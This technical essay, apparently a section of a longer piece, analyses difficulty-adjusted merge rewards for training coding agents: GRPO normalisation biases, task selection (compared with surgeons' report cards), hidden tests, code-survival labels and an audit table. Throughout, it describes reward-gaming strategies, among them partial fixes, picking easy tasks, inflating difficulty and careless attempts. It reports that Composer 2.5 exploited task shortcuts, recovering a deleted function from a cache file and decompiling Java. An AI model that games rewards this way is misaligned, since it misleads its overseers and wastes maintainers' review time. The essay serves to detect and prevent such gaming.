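
Suppose that the estimates are accurate, and that the agent is somewhat better than the reference on both easy and hard tasks.

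| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's merge probability | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Reference merge probability | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Average raw reward | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Average after subtracting the reference | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average after dividing by the reference | 1.06 | 1.60 |

The raw reward favours the easy task, and both adjustments favour the hard one. With subtraction, a merge on the hard task scores 0.75 and a rejection scores −0.25. With division, a merge scores 4 on the hard task and 1.25 on the easy one, and a rejection scores 0.

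If users assign the tasks, the amount subtracted is the neutral baseline described earlier. If the agent picks tasks from a backlog, that amount depends on its choice, so the goal changes from maximising merges to maximising the margin over the reference. An operator may want the second goal, but should choose it deliberately.

Division changes the goal even for assigned tasks, because it makes updates from the hard task 3.2 times as large relative to those from the easy one. Neither adjustment removes the advantage of a partial fix, because partial and complete fixes for the same task have the same reference.

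Time can also undo the correction. If the hard task takes five hours and the easy one takes one, subtraction gives 0.03 per hour for the hard task and 0.05 for the easy one. Under a fixed budget of hours, the agent would do best to return to easy work. An operator can reduce this pressure by limiting the number of tasks instead of the hours, or by making the charge for effort rise more slowly as a run gets longer. Cursor uses a penalty of the second kind in training Composer 2:

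penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, while k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, raising x from 10 to 100 increases the penalty about fourfold, from 4.6 to 18.1. The penalty still makes hard tasks less attractive, but less so than a penalty proportional to effort would.

The two formulas also lead an agent to choose tasks from different parts of the backlog. Suppose an agent's ability is half a unit above the reference's in the item response model, so its odds of a merge are 1.65 times the reference's on every task.

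| Reference | Agent | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.019 | 1.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.868 | 0.068 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.122 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.105 | 1.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 1.63 |

Subtraction favours tasks of medium difficulty, where extra ability changes the outcome most often, while division favours nearly hopeless tasks. If the agent is weaker than the reference, every difference is negative, so an agent that is allowed to decline tasks does best by attempting none. The operator should therefore choose a reference that the agent can already beat.

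### When merges are rare

Division is very noisy on the hardest tasks. Suppose the agent and the reference both have a merge probability of 0.02. A merge then pays 1/0.02, or 50, and the average reward is 1. The variance is

0.02 × 50² − 1² = 49

so the standard deviation is 7. On an easy task where both probabilities are 0.80, the average is also 1, but the variance is 0.25. To estimate the average reward on the hardest tasks with a standard error of 0.1, the operator would need 4,900 decisions. With subtraction, the variance at 0.02 is only 0.0196, although the reward then says little about an agent that rarely succeeds.

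Errors in estimating the reference agent's success rate add to the problem. If the true rate is 0.02 and the operator estimates it from 100 runs, there is a 13% chance that the agent never succeeds and the formula divides by zero. There is a 27% chance that it succeeds exactly once, which doubles the reward to 100.

The operator can cap the reward for a merge at 10 by never dividing by less than 0.10. For a task with a 0.02 chance of being merged, the cap reduces the variance from 49 to about 2, but it also reduces the average reward from 1 to 0.2, so the agent again has a reason to avoid the hardest tasks.

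The operator can also group tasks into a few difficulty bands and use one reference probability for each band, which averages out much of the error in individual estimates. The bands have to be fairly narrow, because an agent that can choose its tasks will favour the easiest ones in each band. The reward also changes suddenly between bands, so arguments over difficulty labels will concentrate on tasks near the boundaries.

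### Hard work that isn't worth doing

None of these formulas includes the task's value. Rewriting a working script that runs once a year might have a reference probability of 0.25. Dividing by that probability would give the rewrite an average reward of 1.60, even if nobody benefits from it.

The operator can add a value weight v, set before the agent starts by someone who gains nothing from a high number. If the easy task has a value of 1 and the rewrite has 0.1, multiplying the divided rewards by v gives 1.06 and 0.16. This fixes the example, but for an agent that chooses its own tasks it is simpler to leave difficulty out:

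reward = v × (1 if merged, otherwise 0) − cost of review and compute

If a hard task matters, v already gives the agent a reason to attempt it. A bonus for difficulty would reward the agent for choosing the harder of two equally useful tasks.

One reason to reward difficulty is that maintainers may find it easier to judge than value. Another is that an agent that practises hard tasks may acquire skills that are useful later, and the value of today's issue doesn't include that benefit. But the operator can provide that practice through the choice of training tasks, without rewarding a deployed agent for seeking difficult work.

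### Comparing several attempts at one task

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, doesn't need a separate reference agent. The model attempts the same task several times, and the operator scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average reward for a task makes each score relative to the model's own success on that task. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives more weight to both very easy and very hard tasks, although it might look like a correction for difficulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) named this the question-level difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

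With eight attempts and a reward of 1 or 0 for each, the standard deviation of the rewards is largest when half the attempts succeed. The last two columns use a formula for the size of the whole update on a task, from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The calculation assumes that successful and failed attempts differ by the same amount in every row.

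| Successes out of 8 | Score of a success, undivided | Score of a success, divided | Update, undivided | Update, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | none or 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

A task has the largest update when half its attempts succeed, with or without division by the standard deviation. When one or seven of eight attempts succeed, the division raises the update from 44% to 66% of that maximum. Its effect on individual scores grows with group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks these scores by nearly a factor of three when one of eight attempts succeeds, and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128.

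For large groups, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's division weights each gain in success probability by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current probability. The weight is 2 when p is 0.50 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. In the running example, the weight is 2.80 for the easy task at 0.85 and 2.04 for the hard one at 0.40. The division would give the easy task 37% more weight, while a designer worried about easy work would want the hard task to get more.

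Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on 215,608 maths problems, using one model's success rate on each. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 24.7% of the training signal with division, compared with 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. With division, the hardest quarter of problems in that simulation reached an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 without it. But each simulated problem had its own adjustable number, so learning one couldn't interfere with learning another, as it can in a language model.

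When all attempts in a group have the same result, the model learns nothing from them. For the maths problems, this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. Some operators discard such groups, which distorts the scores in those that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that successes then get too little credit on hard tasks and too much on easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. With eight attempts and no division, a success should score 0.95 on a task with a 5% success rate but averages 0.83, and should score 0.05 on a task with a 95% success rate but averages 0.15.

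Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation when it trains Composer 2, for a related reason. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because of a small style bonus. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalised scores become +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed. A merge reward with a small bonus for tidy code would have the same problem.

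GRPO has a second bias that can favour short attempts even if the reward ignores size. According to Liu and colleagues, the original method divides each attempt's update by its length. If one successful attempt has 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) and another has 4,000, each token of the shorter one is reinforced four times as strongly. Among failures, longer attempts get a weaker penalty per token. Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in a version they call Dr. GRPO, and Cursor also removed the division by length. Tokens include reasoning as well as code, so a shorter attempt does not always mean a smaller change. But an auditor who finds that training has made an agent's changes smaller should check for this division before attributing the effect to the merge reward.

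### Only one decision per issue

A real issue usually gets one merge decision. With only one reward in the group, the average equals that reward, so the score is always zero and the agent learns nothing. An operator who wants to use merges as the reward has to simulate the rest of the group or replace the group average with a prediction.

To simulate a group, the agent makes eight private attempts at each issue, and tests or a trained critic score them all, but maintainers see only one. This produces a full group for each issue, but the agent is now learning to satisfy the tests or the critic, and the merges serve mainly to check those scores. The operator should sometimes submit an attempt chosen at random. If it always submits the highest-scoring one, maintainers never see the attempts that scored poorly, and nobody can find out whether those low scores were accurate.

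The operator can predict the probability that an attempt will be merged and subtract it from the reward, so the agent submits only one attempt per task. If the operator fixes the prediction before the agent acts, prediction errors only add noise to training on assigned tasks. The operator can then divide all scores by the whole batch's standard deviation, which scales every task equally and avoids the difficulty bias.

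For assigned tasks, the prediction is safer because the reward still depends on a real decision. But training with it uses one attempt per issue, compared with eight for the simulation, so it needs many more issues.

### Giving the agent harder tasks

An operator can assign more hard tasks instead of increasing the reward for them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this approach. The model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

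On average, attempting a task four times as often has the same effect on training as multiplying its reward by four, though multiplying the reward is noisier. If the task has a success probability of 0.25, the reward from one attempt with a weight of 4 has a variance of 3, while the total reward from four separate attempts has a variance of 0.75. But with a merge reward, the repeated attempts would require maintainers to review four times as many pull requests.

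Sampling also leaves the decision to the operator. The agent gets no bonus for a hard task, so it has nothing to gain from making one look harder. This protection weakens if the operator measures difficulty by the agent's own behaviour. For Composer 2, Cursor identified harder tasks partly by how many turns and reasoning tokens the model used in its attempts. A model could therefore make an easy task look hard by wasting effort on it, though it would gain no direct reward.

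Assigning tasks that the agent never solves is of little use, and tasks it solves only occasionally need large groups of attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a success probability of 5%, GRPO needs groups of 69 to get 95% of the signal available from very large groups, compared with 11 at a probability of 50%. Ge and colleagues suggest using predicted difficulty to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

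A task can also be hard to solve the intended way but easy to solve another way. Composer 2.5 recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another case it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an external interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. An operator who sees success rise suddenly on hard tasks should read some of the solutions before raising the difficulty further.

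### Testing the adjustment

An agent, or anyone who profits from its score, can exploit a difficulty adjustment in several ways, most obviously by inflating the difficulty labels. If somebody moves the easy task's reference from 0.80 to 0.25, its average reward rises from 0.05 to 0.60 with subtraction and from 1.06 to 3.40 with division. An agent that writes its own issues could do this by making simple work sound difficult. To detect inflation, the operator can have a second person label a sample of tasks without seeing the first labels, or run an unchanged reference agent on tasks newly labelled as hard. If that agent's success rate rises from 25% to 45% over several months, the label is being applied to easier tasks than before.

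References also go out of date without anyone manipulating them. A new build tool might make one kind of task easy for every agent, but with the old reference of 0.25, the task would still be rewarded as hard. Rerunning the reference agent on a sample of tasks in the current environment would reveal this. An operator that wants a newer reference agent may not have to start again. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and that of its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and instructions. Their predictions for unseen combinations of model and scaffold reached an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 0.949 from a statistical model fitted to all the results. This works only if the data include the model and the scaffold, each in other combinations.

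Old public tasks can also look easier than similar new ones if the reference agent has memorised their solutions. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that models could reproduce its solutions from memory.

Dividing the reward by the reference can also encourage careless attempts at very hard tasks. Suppose the reference is 0.02, and the agent can make a hasty attempt in a tenth of the usual time with a 0.01 chance of a merge. One hundred such attempts produce one merge on average, which earns a reward of 50, and 99 rejections, which carry no penalty. If each rejection takes half an hour to review, maintainers lose about 50 hours. Subtracting the reference instead gives a total of −1, a very small penalty for so much wasted time. With division, a penalty of 0.25 for each rejection reduces the total to about 25, and also capping the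 reward for a merge at 10 brings it to about −15. A tester can detect the behaviour by looking for more attempts at hard tasks, shorter runs and a falling success rate.

Selection within a difficulty band is harder to see, because every label may be correct. Suppose a band contains tasks with reference probabilities from 0.10 to 0.40, and the operator subtracts their average of 0.25. An agent no better than the reference can earn 0.15 per task by choosing those at 0.40. The agent in the running example earned the same amount on hard tasks by being better than the reference. To distinguish selection from skill, the tester can run the reference agent on the tasks the agent chose and on those it passed over. If the reference completes 35% of 200 chosen tasks and 20% of 200 others from the same band, the agent has been choosing the easier ones.

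### Heart surgeons and risk-adjusted report cards

Heart surgery provides evidence of selection under an adjusted score, though among people and institutions rather than trained agents. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the same year Pennsylvania started a similar programme. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

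New York's adjustment resembles the divided reward. The state uses clinical records covering about 40 conditions to predict each patient's chance of dying in hospital. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) calculates a risk-adjusted rate by dividing a hospital's actual mortality by its predicted mortality, then multiplying by the state average. If a hospital's actual mortality is 4%, its predicted mortality is 5%, and the state average is 2.55%, the adjusted rate is 2.04%.

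*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why hospitals and surgeons might still avoid very ill patients. First, they can see signs of risk that the records leave out, as an agent might recognise an easy task from details that its difficulty label doesn't cover. Second, weaker surgeons may prefer healthier patients because their results with those patients are almost as good as the best surgeons' results. Similarly, in the coding example, the agent and the reference differ by 5 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. Third, results for very ill patients vary more, and a surgeon may fear a few unlucky deaths more than they value a few lucky recoveries. This third reason doesn't apply to an agent trained on its average reward, but it might apply to a company that depends on its place in a ranking.

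Dranove and colleagues tested for selection by using Medicare records for elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured illness by a patient's hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. After the report cards began, the illness of bypass patients fell by 3.74% to 5.30% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such fall. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients.

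Among the sicker heart attack patients, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by roughly 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, since their mortality rose significantly under only one of the two assumed starting dates. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had the operation, as earlier studies had done, mortality appeared to fall by about one point. They attribute this to a healthier mix of patients rather than better care. An operator who looks only at the tasks an agent attempts could similarly mistake an easier mix of tasks for a better agent.

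Cutler and colleagues found more favourable results when they compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state identified a hospital as having high mortality, it performed about 10% fewer bypass operations. The drop was among less severely ill patients, and the number of operations on the most ill did not change significantly. The hospital's risk-adjusted mortality also fell by 1.2 percentage points, though some of that may be a return to normal after unusually bad results. The comparison also can't rule out that all hospitals in the state had become more selective, which is closer to what Dranove and colleagues tested.

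Healthcare Economist's *Are high-quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients* (2007) discusses a New York study by Glance and colleagues, which found that good surgeons did operate on high-risk patients. The post adds that good surgeons might be recording more of their patients as high-risk, much as a coding task's difficulty label might be inflated, but gives no evidence that they were. The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* cites work by Joynt and colleagues that found no overall difference in heart patients' mortality between states with and without public reporting. Selection could therefore have occurred without causing a lasting rise in deaths. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years and the longer-term benefits might be large.

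It may also matter whether agents are scored individually or as a team. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One*, argues that scoring hospitals may encourage surgeons to divide patients among themselves more efficiently, while scoring surgeons may encourage them to avoid risky patients. An operator with several agents could score them as a team, so that sending a hard task to the strongest agent helps the shared score.

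Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation, because a hospital can't improve that score by declining to operate. California and Wisconsin reported results by illness, and they found no robust evidence of selection there. However, those reports used less detailed records and may have had little influence. The equivalent for a coding agent is to choose a backlog in advance and count every task in it, including those the agent never attempts.

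## Checking the result with mix-adjusted rates, complete fixes and lasting code

A rising merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent trained on merges has improved, because the rate also rises when the work gets easier.

### A higher rate with no improvement

Pinna and colleagues report merge rates of about 82% for documentation and 66% for features. At those rates, an agent that does equal amounts of each has an overall merge rate of 74%. If documentation grows to 80% of its work, the overall rate rises to 78.8%, even though the agent is no better at either.

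A mix-adjusted merge rate removes this effect by recalculating the rate for a fixed mixture of tasks:

1. Choose the mixture before training, preferably from the work the project needs. Here it is half documentation and half features.
2. Calculate the merge rate for each task type in each period.
3. Multiply each rate by that type's fixed share and add the results.

| | Documentation merged | Features merged | Documentation's share of work | Raw rate | Mix-adjusted rate |
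|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 66% | 50% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| After, if skill is unchanged | 82% | 66% | 80% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| After, if the agent is worse at both | 80% | 62% | 80% | 76.4% | 71.0% |

In the last row, the raw rate rises by 2.4 points while the agent gets worse at both kinds of work.

The mix of tasks can also shift toward harder work. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its tasks that were features grew by 9.8 percentage points. If those features replaced documentation, the change in mix alone would have lowered the rate by about 1.6 points, so the raw figures would slightly understate the improvement. The rise could still come from users learning which tasks to assign.

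Adjustment makes the estimate noisier. If 80 of the agent's latest 100 pull requests are documentation, half of the adjusted rate depends on only 20 feature pull requests. The adjusted rate then has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, compared with 8 for the raw rate. If the agent stops submitting feature pull requests, the operator can't calculate the adjusted rate and should report that instead of dropping the category.

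The adjusted rate also doesn't account for changes in difficulty within a category. Suppose maintainers merge 80% of small features and 52% of large ones, and the agent submits equal numbers of both, which gives the 66% above. If small features become 80% of the features it submits, the feature rate rises to 74.4% and the mix-adjusted rate to 78.2%, again without any improvement in the agent's ability. Dividing each category into difficulty bands reduces this problem, but the agent can still choose easier changes within a band, and the bands don't address partial fixes.

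### The same hard tasks at every checkpoint

With a fixed set of hard tasks, the agent cannot choose its own work. The operator selects perhaps 200 tasks with low reference merge probabilities, keeps them out of training, and gives them to every checkpoint with the same tools and time limit. A change succeeds if it passes hidden tests that cover the whole request, as in the before-and-after test of avoidance, which can use the same tasks.

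Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the later checkpoint fails 30 tasks that the earlier one solved, and solves 15 that the earlier one failed. The success rate has fallen by 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 14 points. With the interval calculated earlier for independent runs, roughly 10 points either way, the operator couldn't rule out that nothing had changed. Running each task only once still leaves some luck in the result, which averaging several runs would reduce.

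The tests that come with a pull request are a poor substitute for hidden ones. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes. The fixes' own tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed without the fix. Another test in the study allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that already took about 41 microseconds, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

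Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines. On these tests, the old and new versions gave different outputs in 24 of the 30 fixes. Ten of these differences were intended or harmless, and the other 14 are the behaviour changes reported earlier. One of those 14 fixes replaced a linear search with a binary search that could miss a key if a program had inserted the keys in descending order.

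The operator should therefore check the hidden tests before relying on them. The tests should fail on the original code and on deliberately incomplete solutions, and pass on a complete solution, including one written in a different style from the reference. For a bug that affects several places, the operator can start with a complete fix, reintroduce the bug in one place at a time, and confirm that a test fails each time.

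A fixed task set becomes less useful as agents improve. Once a checkpoint solves 95% of the tasks, the set can still reveal a decline but has little room to show progress. Adding a harder set while keeping the old one lets the operator measure further progress and still compare new checkpoints with earlier ones. The operator should also reserve some tasks for occasional use, because repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best score gradually fits the agent to the set.

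### Paying for the whole task

The operator can also put hidden tests into the reward. With completion credit, a merge earns the reward only if the change passes tests for the whole request. In the example of the bug with 12 affected places, this lowers the expected reward for the one-place fix from 0.80 to 0, while the expected reward for the complete repair stays at 0.60.

Incomplete tests can restore the preference for the partial fix. Let m be the chance that the tests fail to notice the missing work, and f the chance that they wrongly reject a complete repair. The partial fix then has the higher expected reward if

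0.80m > 0.60(1 − f), which rearranges to m > 0.75(1 − f).

If the tests never reject a complete fix, the agent gains from partial fixes only when the tests miss the gap more than 75% of the time. If the tests wrongly reject 20% of complete fixes, that threshold falls to 60%. Both figures assume that the agent can't tell which tasks have weak tests. If it learns that one repository's tests cover only the place named in the bug report, it gains by making partial fixes there, however good the tests are elsewhere.

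Giving credit for the share of tests passed is risky for a similar reason. Suppose nine of ten tests cover the place in the bug report and one covers the other 11 places. The partial fix passes nine, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, which is again more than the complete repair's. Credit should depend on how much of the requested behaviour works, not on how many tests cover each part.

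### Merges and survival as labels

Writing hidden tests for every issue takes a lot of work, so operators may want a signal that is easier to collect, such as code survival. Wang and colleagues compared code survival with merges by training critics on each label.

They divided 38,241 conversations with a coding agent into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares the work finished. If a conversation led to a pull request, they gave every linked segment the same merge label, 1 or 0.

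For the survival label, the researchers searched the agent's tool outputs for evidence that a segment had created a particular commit, and left ambiguous cases unlabelled. They then calculated the share of lines added or modified by the segment's commits that remained in the final merged change. For the most successful critic, a segment counted as a success only if all of those lines remained.

A language model also marked every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo work. Some critics learned to predict these features along with the outcome.

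| | Merge | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled segments for training | 8,203 | 4,266 |
| Labelled segments for testing | 1,547 | 1,083 |
| AUC, trained on the outcome alone | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| AUC, trained on the outcome and features | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Benchmark problems solved by the attempt the critic chose from eight | 72.1% | 73.8% |

The last row is for critics trained with the features. The survival critic has an AUC of 0.69 and the merge critic 0.58, where chance is 0.5. The study scored each critic against its own label, so the result shows only that the survival critic predicted survival better than the merge critic predicted merges. It doesn't show that survival is a better measure of useful work, because a label can be easy to predict if it reflects something trivial, such as the length of a change.

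The gap also depends on how the researchers trained the critics. Without the extra features, the two scores were almost equal. With those features, two other versions of the survival critic did little better than chance. The version that counted survival of at least 0.5 as success had an AUC of 0.54, and the version that predicted the exact share had an AUC of 0.51.

The benchmark row is a fairer comparison because both critics were evaluated on the same test-based outcome. It covers 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The critics differed by 1.7 points, or two or three problems, and both did much better than random choice, which solved 57.9%.

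Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the 3,673 segments with perfect survival. It solved 252 of 500 benchmark problems, compared with 233 before fine-tuning and 231 after training on the same number of randomly chosen segments. This result is encouraging for filtering by survival, but they didn't train a model on merged segments for comparison.

On two benchmarks, segments marked as incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In real use they succeeded 1 point more often, a difference that could easily be chance. A user can finish incomplete work in a later segment, so this doesn't prove that maintainers accept partial fixes. Still, an operator shouldn't expect labels from real use to penalise incomplete work as hidden tests do.

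### Survival can favour small or quiet changes

In the critic study, survival is measured only up to the merge, so a partial fix gets a perfect score if all its lines reach the merged change. Requiring perfect survival also puts long changes at a disadvantage. If each line independently had a 0.1% chance of being rewritten during review, a 10-line change would survive intact 99% of the time and a 300-line change 74%.

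Measuring survival after the merge puts larger units of code at a disadvantage when one edit anywhere counts as a modification of the whole unit. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, people and agents later modified 34.5% of human-written lines, but 88.2% of the files that human pull requests had changed.

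Counting individual lines avoids that effect, and small changes don't necessarily last longer by this measure. On average, 38.0% of the lines in a Devin pull request had changed, but only 23.6% of all Devin's lines had, because lines in its large pull requests lasted longer than those in its small ones. A single pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines, so the 23.6% figure depends heavily on one case.

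The evidence that survival favours rarely edited code is stronger. The study tried to predict whether anyone would later modify a file containing agent code. A model using the file's size and recent changes had an AUC of 0.78, while a model using the code itself had 0.70. An agent rewarded for survival could therefore gain by working in files that people rarely edit.

An operator can reduce this advantage by comparing the agent's lines with other lines of the same age in the same file. Suppose 95% of the other lines last six months in a quiet file and 60% do in a busy one. If 90% of the agent's lines last that long in the quiet file and 70% in the busy one, its work did better in the busy file compared with the surrounding code. Code that nobody uses will still survive, so this correction doesn't measure value.

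### What happened to the code after merging

Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. A second study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), ran 88 analyses of the same set of pull requests with different ways of tracking and counting lines. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction.

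The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that Devin's code was modified sooner. Only three did so after accounting for how one commit can change many lines in the same repository, which is no more than random labels would produce. An operator should therefore choose the method before comparing checkpoints, or it could pick whichever method makes the new checkpoint look best.

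How long code survives doesn't show why it was changed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), a study of 182 repositories, found that agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall as people's, but significantly more bug fixing. Agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's work that nobody reviewed was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. This is another reason to watch for an agent moving to lenient repositories.

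The finding about bug fixing is less certain than the overall rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each later commit. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels. In the team's earlier study, a rule that searched for "auth" to find security work also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. These false matches made preventive work look much more common for agents' code than for people's.

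Evidence that a change works is often missing when a merge is decided, too. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 1,130 performance pull requests by agents and the same number by people. More than 80% in each group reported some validation, but only about half of those gave a performance figure, which works out to roughly 42% of each group. People's pull requests therefore often lack measurements as well, and an operator comparing checkpoints should run its own measurements.

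Measures of later quality can bring back a preference for small changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code scanner before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents introduced more problems per fix than others, but most of the difference disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. Penalising the raw number of problems would therefore favour short fixes, while penalising problems per line would reward adding unnecessary lines. Counting problems per completed task avoids both, provided the tasks are comparable.

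Reversions, where a project undoes a merged change, are a clearer sign of trouble. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the rate of people's, and Devin's at about 1.3 times the rate of people's. The rates for the other three agents weren't detectably different from people's. But reversions are too rare for quick checks. If the usual rate were 2%, the operator would need about 1,140 merged pull requests from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

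### An audit of the trained agent

The operator should record the measures below before training and at every later checkpoint. Gaming here means gaining reward without doing more useful work. Each change in the first column can also have a cause other than gaming.

| What changed | Innocent explanation | Check that separates it from gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Change size: pull requests got smaller | Users assigned smaller tasks, or the agent wrote tighter code | Give the old and new checkpoints the same tasks. Smaller changes that pass hidden tests for the whole request aren't partial fixes |
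| Declined tasks: the agent refuses, asks questions or gives up more often | Requests became vaguer, or the agent recognises work it can't do | Clarify the requests and require an attempt. If the agent can complete many of the tasks it declined, it was avoiding them |
| Completion: more merged changes leave work undone | The issue described only part of the problem | Ask someone who hasn't seen the change to list what the request required, then test each item |
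| Linked pull requests: more of them per finished task | Maintainers asked for smaller changes | Check the review comments, and check the logs for finished code that the agent held back for a later pull request |
| Repository mix: more work goes to projects with high merge rates | More users there adopted the agent, or the projects improved their build instructions | Find out who chose the projects, then have reviewers assess a sample of changes without knowing where they came from |
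| Reversions: projects undo fewer changes | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Compare reversions of other people's changes to the same files over the same period. If those are equally rare, the agent may have moved to quieter code |
| Reopened issues: more of them after a merge | Somebody found a variation that nobody knew about, as with the Base64 decoder | Compare the new complaint with the original request. If the request already covered it, the first fix was partial |
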